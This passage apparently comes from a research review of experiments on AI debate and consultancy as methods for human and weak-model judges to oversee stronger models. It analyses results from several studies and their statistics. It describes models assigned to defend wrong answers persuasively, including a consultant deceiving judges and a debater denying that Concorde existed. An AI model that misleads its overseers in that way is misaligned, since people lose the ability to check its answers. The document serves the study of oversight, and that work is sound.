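Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could question them and decided when to stop, with a small point penalty for each extra round. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned one person, who had twice the space and a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

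Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, so if they had answered then, they would probably have been right about half the time.

Debate's advantage seems to come from the opponent's ability to quote evidence that a dishonest consultant can hide. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of all consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from the consultant. Hearing more genuine quotes from one side didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for the two debaters combined, and consultancies lasted four rounds on average,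 compared with 2.7 for debates.

When GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting only about a third as much new text per round as the humans and often repeating itself. When it was the consultant, judges were more accurate if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they could tell when it was lying.

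### The dispute over the 2023 result

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the result was really negative and that academic incentives had led the researchers to present it as promising. The reader pointed out that only one pair of the four conditions differed significantly (p = 0.04), and thought the effect was smaller than even a sceptic about debate would have expected. Another participant replied that several of the same researchers had already published two null results and had said so in the titles.

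Julian Michael replied that he considered the result positive. He and his colleagues had expected human debate and human consultancy to differ, so comparing the two was their main test from the start. He acknowledged that they hadn't corrected for making several comparisons. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. He also thought consultancy was a fairly strong baseline, because a patient judge can keep questioning a consultant until satisfied. He thought the result should be read as a trade-off between accuracy and effort.

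On its own, the experiment is weak evidence that debate makes verdicts more accurate, but it isn't evidence that debate fails. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit, calculated from the published counts, runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. The researchers also didn't assign sessions to the conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over that time. The two best judges were researchers on the project, who made no mistakes in 36 debates between them. Without those debates, the other judges' accuracy is about 80%, but the pair also judged consultancies, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the 74% for consultancy. The reduction in rounds is much better established, with a probability below one in ten thousand of arising by chance.

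### Optimised AI debaters and trained judges

The experiment by Khan and colleagues is larger and has a clearer result. Both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. For every turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers tried out the format on people for five weeks. In the main test, 21 trained judges then gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether one model was arguing or two.

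Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges read a finished transcript and when they could question the models between rounds. Questioning the debaters didn't improve accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. A debate tool may therefore lose little by offering a finished debate without a chat box.

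As a baseline, judges saw only the question and the two answers, and they were right in 60% of 480 judgements. Those judgements covered only 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. But it is large, and it brings the judges close to the 89% that people with access to the text had achieved on a similar set of hard questions.

The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75% sure of 65% of their debate verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Judges in the New York experiment were less reliable when highly confident, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a human debate. Khan and colleagues' judges had spent an hour or two on a calibration exercise, which may partly explain the difference.

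Poor choice of quotes by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the judges' mistakes, often when the story contained a passage that would have settled the matter. In 25% of the mistakes, judges missed evidence they had been shown. This suggests that better searching within sources could help a debate tool more than better rhetoric.

The models also tended to concede when defending a wrong answer, even after being told not to. These concessions make debate look better than it is, because a debater who gives up doesn't test the method. The researchers revised their prompts to reduce concessions and chose QuALITY partly because its wrong answers are plausible enough for a model to defend.

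### What the quotations contributed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of verified quotes on human judges. That would require running the same debates about a hidden text with and without checking the quotes. As in the COVID-19 experiment, debaters and consultants could cite evidence in the same ways, so the ten-point gaps in the 2023 and 2024 results measure only the effect of adding an opponent.

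The one-turn experiment comes closest to showing that quotations help, since its judges did better with them than without them. But the judges could also click on a quotation to jump to its place in the story, so the benefit may have come from finding the right page quickly. The experiment also doesn't show whether verifying quotations helps, because the writers picked them by highlighting passages in the story and could not fake them.

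Some indirect evidence suggests that quotations matter. In a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 13 of 16 respondents said they relied mostly on quotes. When the researchers used a model as the judge, it did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and quotes, and best with quotes alone. They expect that, without a check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent an alternative plot that a judge with no access to the story couldn't expose. That seems right for a hidden text, though a user who can open the source could also check the debater's claims against it.

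### Why the later experiments succeeded

The results changed from null to positive partly because the researchers compared different things. In 2022, judges without arguments still had the story and well-chosen quotations from both sides. The later experiments compared debate with a single adviser who was wrong half the time. An opponent could easily help judges in that situation even if arguments added nothing in 2022. No later experiment gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the 2022 finding that quotations do as well on their own still stands.

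Michael and colleagues suggest several other reasons. One is that their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. A quarter of their mistaken debate verdicts came after a single round, which fits this explanation, but it is hard to blame haste without knowing how many correct verdicts came equally early. The other evidence is against the explanation. Adding rebuttals in the two-turn experiment changed nothing, and tests with model judges also found no gain from extra rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two.

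Hiding the story is a more convincing explanation. It widens the information gap between debaters and judge, and it stops judges from skimming the story for the answer. The 2022 judges were already right about three-quarters of the time with just the story and some quotations, and many gave the arguments little attention. Judges who see only the question have much more to gain from the arguments. But none of these experiments held the debates constant and varied only the human judge's access to the story, so the explanation remains an inference from studies that also differed in their judges, questions and much else.

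Stronger debaters may also have helped. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, human judges were less accurate, although the questions were different. But weak debaters can't easily explain the 2022 results, because the writers were professionals and the researchers rated their arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

The model's strength doesn't explain GPT-4's failure in the 2023 experiment either. Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 in their first trial with people, without selecting among drafts, and debate still beat consultancy over 567 judgements. Michael and colleagues had only 163 sessions with GPT-4, too few to rule out a ten-point benefit, and used different prompts. Chance and prompting may therefore explain their null result as much as the model does.

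### From one story to a public controversy

A consumer debate tool can copy the quote check directly, and an opponent should still help by supplying what a single adviser leaves out. But the experiments made the opponent's job unusually easy. Both debaters had the entire story, so if one quoted a line out of context, the other could quote the lines around it. In a dispute over a drug or a tax, one side may cite a study the other has never read, and neither can have read everything. Debaters who share a short story almost perfectly meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition that the two sides hold all the relevant evidence between them, but debaters drawing on a scientific literature hardly ever do.

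A story also determines the facts of its own plot. If the text says that the captain died, he died, whereas a study can report a finding accurately and still be wrong. It is also harder to establish that something is missing from a research literature than from a story. A debater who has the story can search it for bounty hunters and report with confidence that there are none, but the claim that "no study has found this effect" depends on how well the debater searched. Careful readers also agreed on the answers to the QuALITY questions, and each question had one right answer among the choices. In a public controversy, both positions may be partly right, or the question may be too vague to have an answer.

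Users of a debate tool also differ from the judges in these experiments. Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour, trained them, and dropped those who gave poor verdicts or explanations. Judges of these stories also had no stake in the outcome. Michael and colleagues note that they didn't test the effect of strong existing opinions, which people often bring to a debate tool.

Most importantly, a user can usually search, which makes them more like the 2022 judges, who could consult the text and gained nothing from the arguments. But though five minutes is enough to find a scene in a short story, a user can't survey the research on a vaccine in that time, so debate could still keep them from missing something important. To test this, researchers would have to compare debate with the same amount of time spent using a search engine or reading a plain list of verified quotes from each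 side, because a gain over consultancy doesn't show whether debate is better than either.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about whether judging debates improves anyone's reasoning. In the one-turn study, workers were about four percentage points more accurate on their last ten tasks than on their first ten. The improvement was about the same with the story alone as with the arguments, and Parrish and colleagues suggest that workers may just have got used to the task. But because the same workers rotated through all three conditions, the design couldn't have detected a skill that they learned from the arguments and then applied in every condition.

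## Experiments on contested claims and readers' prior beliefs

Two research teams asked people for their views before testing them on factual claims, to see how existing beliefs affect debate. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people based on their views on the pandemic, while Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that most people know little about. In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after consultancy. The counts behind these averages suggest that debate did better mainly because it kept people from abandoning correct answers.

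### Believers, sceptics and COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues selected judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States, choosing 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges first assessed claims in consultancies, where one copy of GPT-4o argued for an answer chosen at random, and later in debates. After discarding incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

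Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point gap in final accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The results for the two groups of judges were as follows:

| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
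| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The paper's abstract reports the greatest improvement for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, whereas it made sceptics somewhat more accurate. The sceptics' 4.7 points could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to think that debate works better for one group than the other.

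The sceptics' first answers were also nearly as accurate as everyone else's. This isn't very surprising, because many of the claims have little to do with the opinions that defined the groups. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to be wrong about whether talking can produce droplets small enough to stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. The experiment therefore included people with strong views on the pandemic but often didn't test them on those views.

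### Protection from a bad adviser

Judges who started with the wrong answer were no more likely to correct it in debates than in consultancies. Based on a calculation from the published percentages, they switched to the right answer in 74 of 165 debates (45%) and 79 of 173 consultancies (46%). Judges who started with the right answer gave it up less often in debates (43 of 283, or 15%) than in consultancies (85 of 275, or 31%).

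Consultants who argued for wrong answers caused most of this damage. Judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, but fell from about 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for a wrong one. Mainstream judges were especially easy to mislead. In 76 consultancies, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and faced a consultant who argued against it, and the judge switched to the wrong answer in 46 of them.

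Consultants and debaters could both cite sources, so the ten-point gap reflects the presence of an opposing debater rather than the use of sources. Consultants who were wrong could still be persuasive when they cited sources.

An opponent also makes people less likely to accept good advice. When a judge was wrong and a lone consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it 75% of the time, compared with only 45% in debates, where another model defended the judge's mistake. If an AI is usually right about a question, adding an advocate for the other side could do more harm than good.

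This drawback may be greatest for confident people. Rahman and colleagues divided the judges by their initial confidence. With debate, judges with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their mistakes, those with moderate confidence 50.0%, and those with high confidence 33.3%. With consultancy, the rate fell less, from 53.6% to 46.5% to 41.9%. None of the differences between formats is significant, so debate may not be worse for confident people. But it would make sense if it were, because a debate always gives them an advocate for what they already think, whereas a consultant who disagrees with them argues unopposed.

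How the researchers chose the judges may explain part of debate's advantage. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. For the debates, the researchers kept the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best, and who by then also had more practice. These judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, since first answers were only two points more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies, but careful people may be better at weighing two arguments. Each judge also contributed several sessions, so the 448 sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would. Assigning all 68 judges to both formats in random order would have avoided the selection problem.

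### Scoring confidence

Rahman and colleagues measured the quality of judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Here N is the number of verdicts, confidence is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The judge in the antibody debate began with the right answer at 53% confidence, which scores (0.53 − 1)², or 0.22, and ended with the wrong answer at 78%, which scores (0.78 − 0)², or 0.61. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whether their answers are right or wrong.

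Judges' average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. They began slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, and debate made them slightly better than that. Consultancy made them much worse, because wrong consultants left many of them confident in the wrong answer. In both formats, judges who were more than 80% confident were still too confident.

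The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the improvement reflects the larger number of right answers. The confidence scale also makes the scores harder to interpret. It let judges report 30% confidence in their chosen answer, even though on a question with two possible answers they should then have preferred the other. Judges who did this presumably meant that they weren't sure, but the formula counts their replies as predictions that they were wrong. This makes the comparison with 0.25 rough, though the problem affects both formats.

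### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues looked for topics on which people would have only weak beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, images of black holes, and "mirror" molecules (mirror images of those found in living things). For each topic they wrote a general true statement and a general false one, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements that fit one general statement or the other.

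In the main experiment, each participant judged one debate. They first said which general statement they believed, then chose between two specific ones and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. A separate group did consultancy with the same model.

In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so limited an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable. The rules required the debater on the false side to argue as if reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, even though Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. It told its opponent, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A quick web search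 would have settled the matter, but the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

The debaters don't cite sources in the published part of this debate, and the consultants' instructions don't require any. The experiment therefore tests opposing arguments without required sources, whereas the COVID-19 experiment had sources in both formats. Comparing the two experiments can't show what sources add, because they also differ in topics, models and judges.

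### How large was the improvement?

Among the 92 people who read a debate, correct answers rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), a significant change (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancy, they fell from 41 (51.25%) to 39 (48.75%). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, but they don't report a test comparing the two directly for human judges. Final accuracy was about nine percentage points higher with debate, but a simple test on the final counts shows that this gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.

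The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had aimed for about half the participants to hold the false general belief, and they wrote each false specific statement to follow from it. In the debate group, 45 of the 92 held the false belief, and 20% of them started with the right specific answer. In consultancy, 32 of the 80 held it, and 37.5% of them started with the right answer. The debate group therefore had more mistakes to correct, which makes its improvement look larger but lowers its final score.

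Separating the people who started with a right answer from those who started with a wrong one removes much of this problem, and the result closely resembles the one for COVID-19. Readers of a debate gave up a right answer in 4 of 38 cases (11%), compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy (44%), a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001). But they corrected a wrong answer in 19 of 54 cases (35%), no better than the 16 of 39 in consultancy (41%). At these rates, a debate group that started at 50% correct would have ended at about 62%, a rise of 12 points instead of the observed 16.

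In two further experiments by the same researchers, 232 people read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Among these people and the first 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% before any discussion. This ten-point gain is smaller than the one in the abstract, but it is based on more than three times as many people and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The gap in final accuracy between these 324 people and the consultancy group is also about ten points, but it is still not significant (p ≈ 0.11) because the consultancy group is so small.

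People who started with the wrong general belief were still usually wrong after a debate. In the main experiment, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. This improvement was large but not significant after correction for multiple tests, and their final accuracy was slightly worse than chance. Of those who started with the right general belief, 70% ended with the right answer.

Other design details could have affected the comparison. The researchers seem to have recruited separately for each condition. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and better-paid participants may try harder. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. In every published example, the true position is that the technology exists or is making progress, and the false position is the opposite. Anything that made people more willing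 to believe in new technology would therefore have raised their measured accuracy.

Confidence rose too much in both formats. After consultancy, average confidence was 73%, but only 49% of the answers were right. After debate, it was 68%, with 58% right. Very confident verdicts were still somewhat more reliable than others. In the pooled debate and deliberation data, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Just over a quarter of the verdicts were that confident.

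### Does the benefit reach a related question?

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether what someone learned from a debate helped them answer a question that nobody had debated. After the debate on American policy, for example, they might ask which of two statements about an aircraft accident in 2000 was more likely. In one, the accident involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market for supersonic travel. In the other, it involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft weren't feasible. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out that the first was more likely.

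Of 89 people, 50.6% answered a question correctly before the debate, and 58.4% answered a related question correctly after it. The researchers say that the benefit transfers to related subtopics, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who were asked the same question twice. But the evidence is weak. The final score isn't significantly better than guessing, even without correcting for multiple tests (p ≈ 0.14). The difference between the two groups' final scores could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so similar averages don't establish a similar benefit. The second question may also have been easier or harder than the first.

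The rise in accuracy came entirely from people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy went from 31% to 48%, while accuracy among the others slipped from 73% to 71%. One would expect this pattern if the debate had taught some people a fact about the topic that others already knew. Learning that supersonic airliners existed, and drawing the right conclusion about an accident, is useful, but people could do this without getting better at weighing evidence. A test of reasoning would need a new topic on which the debated facts don't help.

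### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether a jury might make better use of a debate than one reader. They grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three, whose members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases are significant (p = 0.028), but they come from answers the researchers had already collected, so they aren't independent confirmation that debate works.

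Most of the increase comes from the debate, and voting adds only a little. Across the three experiments that supplied the answers, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three such people made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate the juries achieved. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 juries than simple voting did, so it is too early to say that weighting helps.

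In two experiments, people were more confident after discussing a claim, but not clearly more accurate. In the first, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In the second, each of 105 people discussed the claim with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71% to 76%. People may take having discussed a question as a sign that they understand it better.

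Rhetorical style may be one influence that jurors share. In the 369-person test in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, it moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

### Looking up an answer that an AI has already given

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who could search the web to check an AI's answer. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

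Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and revised their estimates again. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

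GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who were given its research questions ended up right 73% of the time, and those who weren't ended up right 74% of the time. So after 20 minutes of research per question, people were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many treated the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another reported finding nothing that specifically disputed the AI and concluded that it must be right. Specialists who reviewed GPT-4's suggested research questions judged only 39% of them likely to help a non-expert discover its mistakes.

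Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Here the participants had got the belief from the AI only a few minutes earlier. The same bias could affect users of any tool that shows a verdict above the debate, because someone who reads the verdict first may search the arguments and sources for agreement. An opposing debater might help by finding the evidence against a wrong answer, which these participants failed to do even with the whole web available. But it would have to find that evidence on questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and a second copy of GPT-4 might not.

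An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to a debate. They gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Those who did were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted and 75% for the model alone. The researchers found no overall advantage for the two-sided arguments. But the experiment included no rebuttals, so it provides little evidence about a full debate.

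### A harder comparison than consultancy

Recchia and colleagues mainly recommend comparing debate and other new methods with "open consultancy", in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. In the usual form of consultancy, the adviser is right only half the time, far less often than people would accept from a real assistant. The researchers knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which a method of oversight had beaten open consultancy.

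In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing from a consultant who was right, and 37% of the time after hearing from one who was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70%, the same as with debate. With an adviser who was right 80% of the time, it would be about 75%. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy could therefore disappear, or become a disadvantage, on questions that the model usually answers correctly.

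This calculation assumes that people would trust a better adviser no more than they trusted the consultant, and that the adviser would be equally persuasive. It also leaves out the questions on which debate might matter most, where a model is confidently wrong and its users don't know it. A fair experiment would include enough of these questions to measure debate's effect separately when the model is right and when it is wrong. A tool that raised accuracy from 37% to 60% on the model's mistakes could be worth having even if it slightly lowered accuracy on the other questions.

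Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who could chat with an AI model did better on difficult factual questions than either the people or the model alone. Participants who got a question right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. This is consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's, which can raise accuracy without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

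### The missing neutral summary

Neither debate experiment had a group that answered twice without any help. Some of the seven-point gain on COVID-19 claims might have come from thinking about the question for another 11 minutes. The comparison with consultancy doesn't rule this out, because a misleading consultant could have cancelled the benefit of the extra thought.

The more important omission is a neutral alternative. *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust* (2025) included one, though it tested AI assistants with political leanings instead of debaters. About 2,500 participants assessed information with the help of differently slanted versions of GPT-4o. They did better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, especially when its politics opposed their own. But they underrated the partisan assistant's help and overrated the neutral one's. Offering two assistants,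 with leanings on either side of the participant's own, closed this gap between perceived and actual usefulness.

These trials are a reason not to assume that neutral help is best, since people may think harder when they know that an assistant is slanted. However, the findings may not apply to debate tools, because a neutral chatbot is different from a neutral account of the evidence, and a chatbot with a political leaning is different from one defending an assigned answer against an opponent.

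The most important comparison for a debate tool is with a single-model summary that sets out the evidence for and against a claim, cites the same sources, and takes as long to read as the debate. Other researchers have compared two-sided explanations with plain reading passages, but neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included such a summary. The COVID-19 experiment could easily have included one, since it already had a pool of sources for each claim. Without this comparison, the gain from debate could come entirely from seeing evidence on both sides, which doesn't require two models to argue.

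Either a debate or a neutral summary could plausibly work better. A summary can show how lopsided the evidence is or point out an ambiguity in the claim, both of which debaters may have reason to leave out. But if the model writing the summary gets a study wrong, nobody challenges the error, and users may trust the summary more because it sounds impartial. An experiment could test these possibilities by giving people either a debate or a neutral summary, each with and without citations, and including claims on which the summarising model is known to be wrong.

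## Experiments with AI models as judges

Many debate tools have an AI model read the exchange and announce a winner, as Debate Engine does with GPT-4o. People who rely on that verdict need to know whether models judge debates well. Model judges are also cheap enough for experiments that would be too expensive to run with people. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

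Such experiments are weak evidence of how a person would judge the same debate. A model may have learned the answer in training, has nothing at stake, and doesn't get tired as the debate goes on. The experiments also can't show whether judging debates improves anyone's reasoning, because an ordinary model retains nothing from one debate to the next.

### Nine tasks and a harder baseline

Until 2024, most of the evidence for AI debate came from experiments using stories that the judge couldn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, taking 128 questions from each set and making about five million calls to models. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. On three of the tasks, only the debaters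 could read an article containing the answer, and a program checked their quotations against it. On the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge and debaters saw the same material, so the debaters could help only by being more capable.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues were cautious about this result because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is probably easy to beat. A judge answering directly, without a debate, was a harder baseline. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate beat a judge who answered without the article, but not one who read it. On the other tasks, debate helped the judge slightly or not at all.

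This suggests that debaters help mainly by giving the judge text it lacks. Users of a debate tool usually lack the text too, since few people have read the trials of a drug they ask about. What the debaters quote may therefore matter more to users than how the debaters argue. This is only an inference, because debaters and consultants could both quote the article.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as Recchia and colleagues later recommended. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that answer, the judge did slightly worse if the answer was right and much better if it was wrong. People showed a similar trade-off in the COVID-19 experiment.

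The models are old now, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates. Later experiments with stronger models found larger benefits, but only for some judges.

### When both debaters are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programming problems and visual puzzles. The debaters chose their own positions, so both could be right or both wrong. The judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and each judged a somewhat larger model from the same family.

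Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions usually did at least as well as those who read the arguments. In one analysis, debates between two proposers changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with showing the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

The judge did particularly badly when both solutions were wrong. On the programming problems, GPT-5-nano was right in only 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% when two consultants each defended a solution without responding to the other. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A tool that turns an open question into two positions could mislead its users in the same way. For example, if whether electric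 cars are good for the planet depends on the electricity supply, a debate between "good" and "bad" may hide that.

### A critic who is free to agree

Three months later, the same two researchers and a colleague reported better results, using mostly stronger models, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy, the critic, stated whether it agreed with the solution and why. Both then gave further speeches over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither format forced a model to argue for something it thought was false.

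The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. All of them had answers that a program could check. The researchers scored the judge with a measure called macro-F1, which starts from this formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using the solutions the judge rejected. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts everything. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of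 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain shrank to about seven points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Most of the improvement came from better handling of wrong solutions. In programming, for example, a critic could name an input on which the code would fail, and the judge could work through that input itself.

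In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. Without a critic, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. Otherwise it tended to summarise what the two sides had claimed.

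Since both conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show which of them matters more. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But it makes sense that a critic no more capable than the judge wouldn't help it, and a tool's designer can compare the two models in advance by giving both of them solutions whose correctness is already known.

### One critique does most of the work

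The three researchers added olympiad-style maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They also reported what happened when the judge saw only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's first message. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
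| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
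| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In seven of the eight rows, the full debate scored within two points of the first critique alone, and in the last row it scored five points lower. For the three pairs that benefited in the original experiment, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

The table also shows that debate's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy, but debate clearly beats showing the judge only the solution in just four. On the maths problems, the consultant's speeches led the judge to accept wrong answers, so it did much worse than if it had seen only the solution. For the larger Qwen pair on maths, debate leads consultancy by about 15 points but the solution alone by only five. For gpt-oss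 on maths, debate has no lead over the solution alone.

A tool could therefore give its judging model an answer and one independent critique, which would take less computation than three rounds of debate. This may not work as well for claims about sources. In the experiment, the judge could see the whole problem, and one failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong. But when a critic quotes a study out of context, the judge may need a rebuttal to see the missing context. The experiment also measured only verdicts, and a person might learn from a rebuttal even if it didn't change their mind.

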